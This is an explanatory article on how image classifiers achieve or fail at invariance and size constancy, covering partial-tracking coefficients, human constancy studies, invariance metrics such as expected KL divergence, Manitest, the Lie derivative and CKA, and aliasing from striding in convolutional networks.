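# Whether image classifiers' learned invariance holds across conditions, and how to test for partial tracking

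## Invariance, constancy and partial tracking: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog", "car" or "teapot". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of its pixels. The first layer computes simple features from these numbers, such as edges and patches of colour. Further layers combine those into features that respond to larger patterns, and the last layer produces one score per category. The classifier picks the category with the highest score. The network learns its features rather than having them programmed by hand. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside the layers until the scores agree with the labels people have given to a large set of example pictures.

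A dog on the far side of a park may cover a few hundred pixels in a picture, and the same dog at arm's length a million, but a classifier should label both pictures "dog". Researchers call this stability invariance. Achille and Soatto (2017) observe in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that people often attribute the success of deep learning to invariance. But the claim is vague until one specifies what stays the same, under which change, and whether the unchanged answer is correct.

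### Invariance, equivariance and nuisance variables

Let x be an image, g a transformation such as enlarging it by half, and f the network's output. The output is **invariant** to g if

f(g·x) = f(x)

for every image in question. The features in the middle of a network usually do something different. Slide the dog to the right and the pattern of feature responses slides to the right as well. Features φ that change in a predictable, matching way are **equivariant**:

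φ(g·x) = g′·φ(x)

where g′ is the change in the features that corresponds to g. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing. Law (2025), in *Invariance and equivariance*, gives a useful pair of examples. A classifier should be invariant to geometric changes of the picture, whereas a segmentation algorithm, which marks out the region each object occupies, should be equivariant, since the regions ought to move with the objects.

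A **nuisance variable** is something that changes the image but should not change the answer, such as lighting or position. Achille and Soatto define it statistically. A variable n is a nuisance for the label y if

I(y; n) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about the other. They call an internal representation z invariant to n if I(z; n) = 0 too. This covers changes that no tidy geometric transformation describes, a lamp-post in front of the dog for instance.

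Under the statistical definition, whether I(y; n) is zero depends on the **input statistics**, meaning how often properties, cues and classes occur, and occur together, in a given set of images. Suppose a collection shows ships mostly from far off and teapots mostly from close up. Then an object's size in the frame carries information about its class, so size isn't strictly a nuisance within that collection. A network trained on those images can lower its error by using size.

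### Ignoring size and recovering size

"Invariant to size" can mean two things that people often confuse, though they are close to opposites. It can mean that a program labels a dog as a dog at any size, so the answer does not depend on size. It can also mean that a program reports a car as 4 m long at any distance. In that case the answer depends on a **real property**, a fact about the object or scene itself such as its length in metres, and not on the camera's position.

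If we double the size of one car in a photograph of a street and leave everything else alone, so that the car still seems to stand on the same spot, the label should stay "car" but an estimate of the car's length should double. If the original car instead drives towards the camera until its image has doubled in size, both the label and the estimate should stay the same. The car's image doubles in both cases, but the right estimate differs because of what surrounds the car in the image.

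A class label rewards only the first achievement. Achille and Soatto prove an inequality that makes this fairly exact. If a representation z keeps everything the image x reveals about the label y, then for any nuisance n that reaches z only through the image,

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

The right-hand side is the surplus, the information z retains about the image beyond what the label needs. If the surplus is zero, z retains no nuisance information, including anything about this particular car's length that the word "car" does not already imply. Ordinary training on labels need not shrink the surplus that far. It does not reward the network for keeping real size and, by itself, puts little pressure on the network to discard it. Whether z retains real size therefore has to be tested, usually with a **probe**, a simple predictor trained to read a property from a network's internal features.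 A probe's result holds only for its **coverage**, the range of conditions, such as camera positions, on which it was fitted.

Psychologists call the second achievement **constancy**, which means recovering a real property correctly even though its image changes. The philosophical paper *Structure Constancy* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. A perceiver shows weak constancy by attributing the same size to an object perceived under two conditions, and strong constancy by also representing that the size is the same in both. A network that turns one picture at a time into one number can show only the weak form, which is the form at issue here.

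### Why one image fits many sizes

An object of real size C, facing the viewer at distance D, fills a visual angle θ with tan θ = C/D. Its apparent size is therefore proportional to its real size divided by its distance. A 4 m car at 20 m, a 2 m car at 10 m and an 8 cm toy at 40 cm all give C/D = 0.2, so their outlines in the picture are equally large, and the visual angle alone cannot determine both size and distance. Millard, Sperandio and Chouinard (2025), in *The size-distance scaling of real objects and afterimages*, write the same relation as s = d × tan θ, where s is perceived size and d is perceived distance.

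The same problem arises for shape. A tilted circle projects an ellipse, but Hatfield (2014) points out in *Psychological Experiments and Phenomenal Experience in Size and Shape Constancy* that infinitely many ellipses at other slants project the same ellipse.

Information about distance has to come from other **image cues**, which are measurable features of the picture that usually go with a real property. One is height in the frame, because more distant objects on level ground appear higher up. Apparent size is a cue to real size, though a poor one on its own. *Perceiving object size in pictures involves high-level processing* (Altan, Boyaci and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly the surroundings affect the size people perceive. Sixteen volunteers compared two cars, one lower and one higher in a photograph of a road. When the two were the same size on the screen, the apparently more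 distant car looked 82% larger on average. The perceived difference was only 6% for two rectangles between bare converging lines and 18% for plain rectangles on the road photograph, so the road's perspective can't be the whole explanation. Turning the road scene upside down weakened the effect.

Because cues of this sort are usually right, a test that uses only typical pictures cannot show whether an answer depends on the real property or on the cue. A **counter-cue example**, an image in which the usual cue points to the wrong answer, can show this. One example is the toy car held so close to the lens that it fills as much of the frame as a real car.

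### Partial tracking and its coefficient

Between full constancy and plain reliance on apparent size lies a large middle ground. **Partial tracking** is a response that systematically falls between the real property and an image cue. For size, a simple model of it is

R = C × (D₀/D)^(1−β)

where R is the reported size, C the real size, D the distance and D₀ a reference distance at which the report is correct. The **tracking coefficient** β runs from 0 to 1. At β = 1 the exponent vanishes and R = C, whatever the distance. At β = 0 the report is S = C × D₀/D, the size an object at the reference distance would need in order to produce the same image. For values in between, the formula rearranges to R = C^β × S^(1−β), a weighted geometric average of the real size and the cue.

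Suppose β = 0.7 and D₀ = 2 m, and a box 50 cm wide moves from 2 m to 8 m. The distance factor is (2/8)^0.3 = 0.66, so the reported width drops from 50 cm to 33 cm. Relying on apparent size alone would have given 12.5 cm. Many boxes are 33 cm wide, so the report looks plausible, and the error is noticeable only when someone compares reports from different distances.

Taking logarithms turns the model into a straight line:

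log R = log C + (β − 1)(log D − log D₀)

For one object, the slope of log reported size against log distance is β − 1, here −0.3. A slope of zero alone doesn't prove constancy, because a program that output "50 cm" for every picture would also produce that slope with this box. A test must therefore vary real size as well as distance.

Psychologists worked out measures of this kind in the 1930s. Robert Thouless showed people tilted discs and asked them to draw the shape as it appeared, and they drew something between the projected ellipse and the true circle. Elner and Wright (2014), in *Phenomenal Regression to the Real Object in Physical and Virtual Worlds*, set out his index, now called the Thouless ratio, beside a close relative, the Brunswik ratio. In the present notation they are

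Thouless ratio = (log R − log S) / (log C − log S)

Brunswik ratio = (R − S) / (C − S)

Each ratio measures how far the report has moved from the cue towards the real size. They differ only in scale, which is logarithmic for the Thouless ratio and linear for the Brunswik ratio. For the box at 8 m, setting the real size C to 1 gives a cue of S = 0.25 and a report of R = 0.66. The Thouless ratio is (−0.416 + 1.386)/1.386 = 0.70, and in this model it always equals β. The Brunswik ratio is (0.66 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.55.

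That gap matters when one compares results, because under the model the Brunswik ratio also drifts with distance while β stays fixed at 0.7:

| Distance | Report as share of real size | Share if only apparent size counts | Thouless ratio | Brunswik ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.23 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 4 m | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 8 m | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 16 m | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

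Someone reading only the last column would conclude that tracking gets worse as the object recedes. Elner and Wright point out that exchanging the near and far objects changes the Brunswik ratio but not the Thouless ratio, which the rows for 1 m and 4 m (half and double the reference distance) also illustrate.

### How constant human vision is

People often don't score β = 1 themselves, so human performance is not a reason to treat it as the only acceptable score. The classic measurements come from Holway and Boring (1941), in *Determinants of Apparent Visual Size with Distance Variant*. Working after midnight in two dark corridors, they showed observers a disc of light at distances from 10 to 120 feet and enlarged it with distance so that it always filled one degree of the visual field. A comparison disc 10 feet away was adjusted until the observer judged the two equal in size. Under full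 constancy, the matched size would increase in proportion to the real size, giving a relative slope of 1. If observers relied only on visual angle, the slope would be 0.

The slope was 1.09 with both eyes open, 0.98 with one eye, 0.44 with one eye looking through a pinhole, and 0.22 when a long black tunnel also hid most of the corridor. A slope of 1.09 means that people overcompensated for distance, so Holway and Boring suspected a small error in the set-up. Their corrected values are 0.93, 0.81, 0.30 and 0.08. They concluded that size constancy is a limiting case and not a general rule.

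These slopes are on the raw scale, like the Brunswik ratio. If the match is correct at 10 feet, a slope of 0.44 read at 100 feet corresponds to a Thouless ratio of about 0.70, similar to that of the imaginary box. A constant β is an assumption to check against the plot. A fixed β below 1 predicts a curve that flattens with distance, but Holway and Boring found that straight lines described their raw sizes best, although Boring's own two-eyed settings did bend.

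Newer studies also find that cues matter, but differ on how much. Millard and colleagues had twenty adults judge the size of rings at about 2 to 6 m. Their judgements departed from perfect scaling by 17% with two eyes, 21% with one eye and 40% in darkness. Scaling was therefore much better in the dark than in the 1941 tunnel experiment, where it nearly disappeared, but the tunnel set-up removed more cues. The percentages also count overestimates and underestimates alike.

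Size constancy looks better in averages over many people. Kavšek (2026), in *Development of size constancy in children*, pooled 24 studies in which participants matched objects for size, and found that adults were close to accurate at every distance. Beyond 10 m, children under five underestimated size by 52% and five- and six-year-olds by 23%. Part of the adults' accuracy may come from reasoning rather than sight. Hatfield describes experiments by Carl Granrud in which some children already knew that distant things look smaller. These children were right on average when asked for the true size of an object 61 m away, but gave sizes that were too small when asked how big it looked. Granrud concluded that constancy at such distances is a correction people make in judgement, a view that conflicts with other theories of its development.

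Matches can also drift towards real size when people are trying to ignore it. Elner and Wright asked people to match only how much of the view two discs filled, with one disc at 1.22 m and the other at 2.72 m. The correct Thouless ratio for that task is 0, but participants still drifted towards real size. Two of them had average ratios around or above 0.5, and one who saw the results afterwards could not believe them. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what participants were asked to match.

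*Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy* (Flachot, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares people and a network on lightness, the perceived shade of a surface, using the same pictures. Observers matched a patch under a lamp to a patch in shadow. The paper's equation has the same form as the line above, with illumination in place of distance, and straight lines on logarithmic axes fitted the human matches well. People averaged a Thouless ratio of 0.32 in the ordinary scenes (0.38 in a later comparison in the same paper). A network trained to estimate reflectance, the share of light a surface sends back, reached 0.79, well above the human average but short of perfect constancy.

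People and the network also relied on different cues. When Flachot and colleagues made the contrast between a patch and its immediate surroundings uninformative, the human ratio fell to 0.09, while the network's barely changed. When they removed the shadows on the floor, the network's constancy dropped substantially, but people's hardly changed.

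## How invariance to a known transformation is measured

One can test whether a classifier is invariant to rotation by rotating each picture in a set and comparing the network's response before and after. The same method works for any transformation that a computer can apply to an existing picture, such as shifting, resizing or removing colour. Real networks are almost never exactly invariant, so a measure has to quantify how far they fall short. Measures differ in whether they compare labels, class probabilities or internal features, in how large a transformation they use, and in how they combine thousands of comparisons into one score. The same network can look very invariant on one measure and hardly invariant on another.

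### Accuracy curves and changes in probability

The simplest measure is a plot of accuracy against the strength of the transformation. In an experiment from *S2P-Net* (2026), a convolutional network (a common type that slides small filters across the picture) learned to distinguish four classes of object. Its training included every angle of rotation but no resizing. On new pictures, its accuracy was 99.8% at the original size and 20.8% at 0.6 times that size, which is no better than guessing.

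An accuracy curve shows where accuracy starts to fall, but it requires correct labels and can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 pictures right at full size and 80 right at half size. The 20 errors may be the same pictures both times or entirely different ones. If they are entirely different, 40 pictures have switched between right and wrong, but the curve is flat. Counting how often the predicted label stays the same detects these switches and doesn't require correct labels.

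A label can also survive while the network's confidence in it falls. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that converts the class scores into probabilities adding up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities p before the transformation with the probabilities q after it:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If shrinking a picture changes a two-class classifier's probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110, or about 0.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The first class still has the higher probability, so counting label changes would not detect this shift. The divergence also depends on the order, since going from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.15 nats.

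Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) average this quantity over many images and randomly drawn transformations in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* and call the result the **expected KL divergence**. It is zero for perfect invariance and has no upper limit. Its weakness is that a tiny divergence can change the predicted label while a large one may not. If the probabilities go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the label changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats, less than a hundredth of the value in the first example.

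Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, propose a score called effective invariance that combines both kinds of information. It is zero if the label changes and √(p̂ × p̂′) otherwise, where p̂ and p̂′ are the predicted label's probabilities before and after the transformation. The first example scores √(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.79 and the flip scores 0. They computed the score for 150 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On four test sets, they compared it with a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. Effective invariance correlated with accuracy at 0.91 or more on all four, while the divergence correlated strongly on only one. Part of that advantage may come from confidence, because multiplying all of a network's class scores by two makes it more confident and raises its effective invariance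 without changing any label.

### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Another way to measure invariance is to find the mildest transformation that changes the classifier's answer, rather than fixing the transformation and measuring the response. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an early systematic method for doing this with several transformations at once. The method lays out a grid of transformations around the original picture, in steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for the scale factor. It searches outwards from the original, testing the nearest untested point each time, and stops at the first picture that receives a different label. The image's score is the distance to that picture divided by a measure of the original's overall brightness. The classifier's score is the average over many images, and a higher score means more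 invariance.

Manitest measures the distance between two images by adding up the small pixel changes along the shortest path of gradual transformations from one to the other. This puts rotations, measured in degrees, and shifts, measured in pixels, on a common scale. Directly comparing the two images' pixel values would not work, because the difference stops growing once a shifted digit no longer overlaps its old position. A short shift and a long shift with a large rotation can then look equally distant.

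Fawzi and Frossard first applied it to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

| Classifier | Test error | Shifts | Resizing and rotation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, flat boundary between classes | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering classifier (fixed filters, not learned ones) | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

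The last two classifiers make almost equally many errors but differ clearly in their invariance to shifts. Data augmentation, or adding transformed copies of the training pictures, raised the score of the curved-boundary machine by around 50%, above that of a convolutional network trained without such copies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a third layer reduced a convolutional network's error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased its invariance. Even so, for an image with an average score, the picture that changed the three-layer network's answer looked almost identical to the original. These networks are very small by present standards, so the scores are of historical interest, but the finding that accuracy and invariance can differ has held up better.

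Manitest reports only the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's label, so it doesn't show whether the classifier recovers under slightly larger transformations or fails under all larger ones. It misses failures between grid points, and its search time grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters. The search compares each new label with the classifier's label for the original image, not with the true label, so it also stops at a transformation that corrects a mistake.

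### Variation over all transformed versions

A third approach is to apply a set of transformations to every image and measure how much the response varies. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, do this for each internal feature separately. They arrange the feature's values in a grid with one row per image and one column per transformation. The variance along each row, averaged over rows, shows how much the feature responds to the transformations. The variance down each column, averaged over columns, shows how much it responds to different images. Their normalised variance is the first average divided by the second.

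Suppose a feature has the values 5 and 6 for an upright and a rotated cat, and 1 and 2 for an upright and a rotated car. The variance across rotations is 0.5 and the variance across objects is 8, so the ratio is 0.06 and the feature is close to invariant. If the values are 5 and 1 for the cat and 6 and 2 for the car, the ratio is 16, and the feature responds mostly to rotation. Dividing by the variance across objects is necessary because features have different scales, so a variance of 0.5 can't be interpreted alone. Using their measures, Quiroga and colleagues found that the pattern of invariance inside convolutional networks barely depended on the random starting weights, but did depend on the dataset and the transformation.

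Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, developed a related family of metrics to separate invariance from accuracy, so none of them uses correct labels. The metric for class probabilities applies every transformation in the set, averages the resulting probabilities, and then averages the KL divergence of each version from that mean. For a picture and its mirror image with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the mean is (0.8, 0.2) and the score is 0.03. The expected KL divergence for the same pair was 0.12, so scores from different measures are not comparable even when both are in nats. A second metric applies the same idea to the features just before the final classification step, dividing their average distance from the mean version by the typical distance between different images. A third measures whether the feature maps in earlier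 layers rotate with the picture.

Kvinge and colleagues trained twenty convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits, ten ordinary and ten with built-in equivariance to rotation. They left out the digit 9 because rotating a 6 can turn it into a 9, which changes the correct label. All the networks exceeded 98% accuracy, but the ordinary networks' feature maps did not become more equivariant during training, apart from a small jump at the start. Their late features and output did become more invariant, so their invariance seems to arise in the final layers rather than gradually through the network. The equivariant networks had more invariant late features when measured by Euclidean distance, but the ordinary networks did when measured by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the feature vectors.

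Kvinge and colleagues then tested whether learned invariance extends to pictures outside the training distribution, such as noisy, blurred or inverted digits, characters from other alphabets and grey photographs. It extended mildly in the late features, where trained ordinary networks were far more invariant than untrained ones and only slightly less invariant than the specially built ones. In the class probabilities, however, untrained networks with random weights were the most invariant by a wide margin, and trained ordinary networks were the least. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network reacts little to any input, and they warn that apparent invariance on very unfamiliar pictures may have the same cause.

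### The Lie derivative for very small transformations

The Lie derivative measures how fast the output starts to change when a transformation has only just begun. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, turned it into a practical test. Let gₜ rotate a picture by a small angle t. For features that ought to rotate along with the picture, one first rotates them back with the inverse of the matching change g′ₜ, and then takes the derivative:

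Lf(x) = d/dt [(g′ₜ)⁻¹ · f(gₜ·x)] at t = 0

If the features are equivariant, the expression in brackets stays constant and the derivative is zero. For class scores, which should not change, g′ₜ is the identity and the formula gives the rate at which the scores change. The local equivariance error is the squared length of Lf(x) divided by the number of outputs, averaged over images.

A derivative has the advantage that the chain rule splits it into contributions from each layer. In a two-layer network, the total is the second layer's contribution plus the first layer's contribution after the second has amplified or dampened it. Gruver and colleagues used this breakdown to trace much of the error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a layer's grid turns into false coarse patterns. Tests that shift pictures by whole pixels do not detect this aliasing.

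Gruver and colleagues also measured 410 pretrained classifiers. More accurate classifiers had smaller equivariance errors. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers, which split the picture into patches and have no comparable built-in rule for shifts. Deng and colleagues' correlations show the same trend with accuracy. Manitest's results are consistent with this trend, because two equally accurate models can still differ. Gruver and colleagues found larger errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on medical images unlike anything in the training set.

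Measuring the derivative tests only small changes to the pictures used, so it doesn't establish invariance to a large change such as shrinking a car to 40% of its usual size. If the derivative were zero at every possible picture, the small steps would add up to invariance under large transformations too. Gruver and colleagues saw similar trends with two other measures that shifted pictures by up to ten pixels, so the results are not limited to shifts of a fraction of a pixel. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) extends the approach to changes in a signal's sampling rate.

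### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Testing features for equivariance with the Lie derivative requires specifying in advance how they should change. A network may encode a rotation in some other way, such as by passing activity from one group of features to another. Several newer measures avoid or reduce the need to specify the change. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) trains two predictors, whose scores can differ: one infers the transformation's parameters from the features before and after it, and the other predicts the new features from the old.

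*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) computes two scores for each layer. The equivariance score is high if some linear combination of the features before the transformation matches some linear combination of the features after it. The invariance score is high only if the same combination works for both. Together, the scores distinguish information that a layer has lost from information that it has only rearranged. In a check with known answers, shifting, resizing or rotating a layer's feature maps left the equivariance score above 0.85, while the invariance score fell sharply. In ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, the equivariance score began at about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score began at about 0.11 and rose.

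Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead compare the similarities between images before and after rotation. If rotating every input only rotates the whole feature space, these similarities stay the same. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two sets of similarities and gives 1 for a perfect match. Under their assumption about the form of the feature change, any lower value rules out exact equivariance, but a value of 1 does not prove it. A value of 1 does not show invariance either, because features that respond strongly to rotation can still produce it.

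They tested four networks on clouds of points, not photographs, and set CKA beside a version of the local equivariance error scaled by the size of the features. Lower is better in both columns:

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained with rotated examples | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotated examples | 0.64 | 0.042 |
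| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The older measure ranks the exactly equivariant network last because it uses the wrong rule for how that network's features should change. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's features are nearly constant, responding to changes in the input over 700 times more weakly than those of the other networks. Lin and colleagues' equivariance score has a related problem, which Schlesinger and colleagues found: it drops when a rotation mixes feature channels without losing information.

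### Why a good score can mislead

A classifier can be invariant by these measures and still be useless. The untrained network is a mild case of this problem. A **constant classifier**, which outputs "dog" with the same probabilities for every picture, is perfectly invariant by all of them: its KL divergence and Lie derivative are zero, its outputs do not vary across transformed versions, and Manitest would never find a transformation that changes its label.

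One defence is to report accuracy next to invariance. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026), for example, lists accuracy on ordinary images, accuracy on transformed images, a combined accuracy and the invariance error. The other defence is to compare how much a feature varies across transformations with how much it varies across images, as the normalised variance does. A feature that never changes would give 0/0, so Quiroga and colleagues set its score to 1 to avoid counting it as invariant.

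Neither defence makes every stable answer trustworthy. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) examines how vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, read charts. It singles out cases where the answer stays the same when the chart's styling changes but is wrong. To catch them, it adds edits that should change the answer in a known way, such as multiplying a data series by a constant. More invariance can also reduce accuracy. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) compared two versions of a network trained from scratch, one that discarded all orientation information before the final step and one that kept it. The first version, which was exactly invariant, was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average across nine datasets.

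Averaging over classes can also hide a few classes with weak invariance. If 95 classes have an expected KL divergence of 0.02 and five have 1.5, the overall average is 0.09, the same as if every class were at 0.09. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute the measure for each class, which is how they found that invariance was weaker for classes with few training images. The worst images within each class should also be examined, since a class average can hide them in the same way.

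If a classifier's features are exactly invariant, its answer must be too, because the later layers receive the same input. If the features are only approximately invariant, the answer can still change. For example, a final step might choose "cat" when the second of two features is positive and "dog" otherwise. Moving the features from (3.0, 0.1) to (3.0, −0.1) would then change the answer, while moving them ten times as far, from (3.0, 0.1) to (1.0, 0.1), would not. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, 2026) compared 20 ImageNet classifiers and found almost no correlation (−0.003) between the stability of their features under shrinking and the scale at which their accuracy broke down. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship remains possible, but the result does not support using feature stability as a substitute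 for testing the answers.

### Blur and borders

The transformation itself can distort the test result. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees or shrinking it to 60% blurs fine detail, because the computer interpolates new pixel values from neighbouring ones. It also leaves empty areas at the edges. Fawzi and Frossard filled these with zeros and Gruver and colleagues with a reflection of the picture, while Kvinge and colleagues covered the corners of every image with a circular mask. A network that reacts to blur or to a black frame will appear to lack invariance to rotation or size.

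Quarter turns avoid both effects because they only rearrange the pixels on a square grid, so Deng and colleagues and Hölzl and colleagues used only these rotations. But a turned picture can still be unfamiliar to the classifier. Hölzl and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell untouched pictures from randomly turned ones. It scored about 50%, which is chance level, on microscope slides of tissue, but 88% on photographs of aircraft. If a classifier changes its answer when an aircraft is turned upside down, the reason may therefore be that such pictures are rare.

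For other angles, Schlesinger and colleagues measured the damage directly by applying CKA to the raw pixels. On a grid of 29 by 29 pixels, 1 − CKA was zero for quarter turns and about 0.0001 for angles in between, and the network's error was about three times that. Both vanished on finer grids. But CKA detects this kind of damage poorly. When they discarded pixels from a feature map without blurring it first, the true equivariance error rose by 62%, while CKA stayed at about 0.999.

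Unlike a quarter turn, shrinking an object always loses detail, because fewer pixels depict it, and no later step fully restores that detail. Kvinge and colleagues' metrics apply only to transformations that can be undone, so they do not cover scaling. A simple control is to shrink a picture and enlarge it again to its original size. Any change in the classifier's output must then come from the lost detail, because the object is as large as before. The space around a shrunken picture needs a separate control, because a plain border looks artificial and a wider view of the scene adds new background.

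## Why convolution and pooling do not guarantee invariance

A small shift of the picture can change a convolutional network's output, even though the network's design is supposed to make such shifts easy to ignore. Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s inspired today's convolutional networks, wrote that shifting the input pattern did not affect the network's final response at all. The reasoning behind this is sound for a network that keeps every value it computes, but practical networks discard most of those values, so their output can depend on where an object falls on the pixel grid.

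### Convolution, pooling and striding

A convolutional layer slides a filter across its input. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same everywhere, so moving a dog's ear in the picture moves the response without changing it. Convolution is therefore equivariant to shifts. To get invariance, many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each map of responses with its average. The average does not depend on where the responses are, so if every earlier layer is equivariant, the final answer is invariant.

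Convolutional networks also use pooling and striding. Pooling replaces each small neighbourhood of values with one value, which in max-pooling is the largest. Striding moves the filter or pooling window several positions at a time, so the layer produces fewer values. A stride of 2 halves the width and height of a map, which greatly reduces computation, and most networks halve their maps several times.

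*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses a row of eight pixels to show the problem. Max-pooling in pairs turns 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 into 0,1,0,1. If the pattern moves one place to the left, with the first pixel wrapping round to the end, pooling pairs different pixels and gives 1,1,1,1. The shift alone doubles the average output from 0.5 to 1.

The problem comes from keeping every second value, not from taking the maximum. With a stride of 1, max-pooling gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1, and this row shifts with the input. Keeping every second value gives either 0,1,0,1 or 1,1,1,1, depending on which positions are kept.

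### Aliasing and the sampling theorem

According to the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples capture a signal only if there are at least two for every cycle of its fastest variation. Variation too fast for the sampling rate causes aliasing, the false coarse patterns mentioned earlier.

In the example, the row 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 has an average of 0.75 and contains a component that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25 from one pixel to the next. Sampling every second pixel picks up only the −0.25 values or only the +0.25 values, so the component becomes a constant added to the true average. The sampled average is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

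The standard remedy is an anti-aliasing filter, which blurs the signal before sampling. Zhang's method replaces each value by a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. These weights cancel the alternating component exactly:

| Step | Original pattern | Pattern moved by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Max-pooling in pairs | 0, 1, 0, 1 (average 0.5) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1) |
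| Max-pooling with blur before sampling | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 (average 0.75) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 (average 0.75) |

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, worked out the general condition. Suppose a map of responses r is smooth enough for its value at any position x to follow from the samples at positions xᵢ by interpolation:

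r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

where B is a fixed interpolation curve. Summing over all x gives K Σᵢ r(xᵢ), where K is a constant. The sum of the samples is then proportional to the sum of the full map, which a shift does not change. If the map varies too quickly for interpolation, this guarantee is lost. It then holds only for shifts by whole multiples of the network's combined stride. In InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network of the time, the combined stride was 60 pixels in each direction, so exact invariance could be expected for only one in 3,600 shifts.

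Blurring helped in practice, but by very different amounts. Zhang measured consistency, which is how often two shifted versions of a picture get the same label. For a network trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, blurring alone raised consistency from 88.1% to as much as 98.1%. Adding shifted copies to the training set instead raised it to 96.6%, and doing both raised it to 98.8%. On ImageNet, blurring raised the consistency of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, by at most 2.1 percentage points. Its accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which was surprising because blurring removes information.

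Blurring can't guarantee invariance in a deep network, because the non-linear steps between layers create new fast variation. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single bright pixel. Blurring with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the pixel and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the neighbouring position. Both add up to 8, but if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6.

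### How often one pixel changed the answer

Azulay and Weiss also measured how often such failures occurred in the networks people were using. They took six pretrained ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 random photographs, and made a pair of almost identical pictures from each photograph in one of four ways:

- They cut out a random square, enlarged or shrank it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
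- They shrank the whole photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

People can't see the difference within any of these pairs, yet with some networks and procedures the predicted label changed in nearly 30% of cases. Moving the cut-out square changed the label less often, in 5% to 14% of cases for the networks listed. The architecture alone did not determine the failure rate, since moving the square changed 6% of labels in one software library's trained ResNet-50 and 14% in another's.

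The shift in these tests was fixed in advance, not chosen to cause errors, so the result differs from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered specifically to fool a network. Azulay and Weiss also recorded how much the probability of the top class changed, to check that the label changes were not all near-ties. When they trained simple classifiers on the features of intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of labels in the early layers and more in deeper ones, as expected from repeated striding.

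Training on random crops did not correct this, even though it made a photograph and its one-pixel shift equally likely to appear. Azulay and Weiss argue that this augmentation produces invariance only for images like the training images, because the training objective does not reward it for others. ImageNet photographs vary little in the position and size of their subjects. Almost all the pictures in the Tibetan terrier class, for instance, are centred close-ups of the dog's face, so a network can fit them without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

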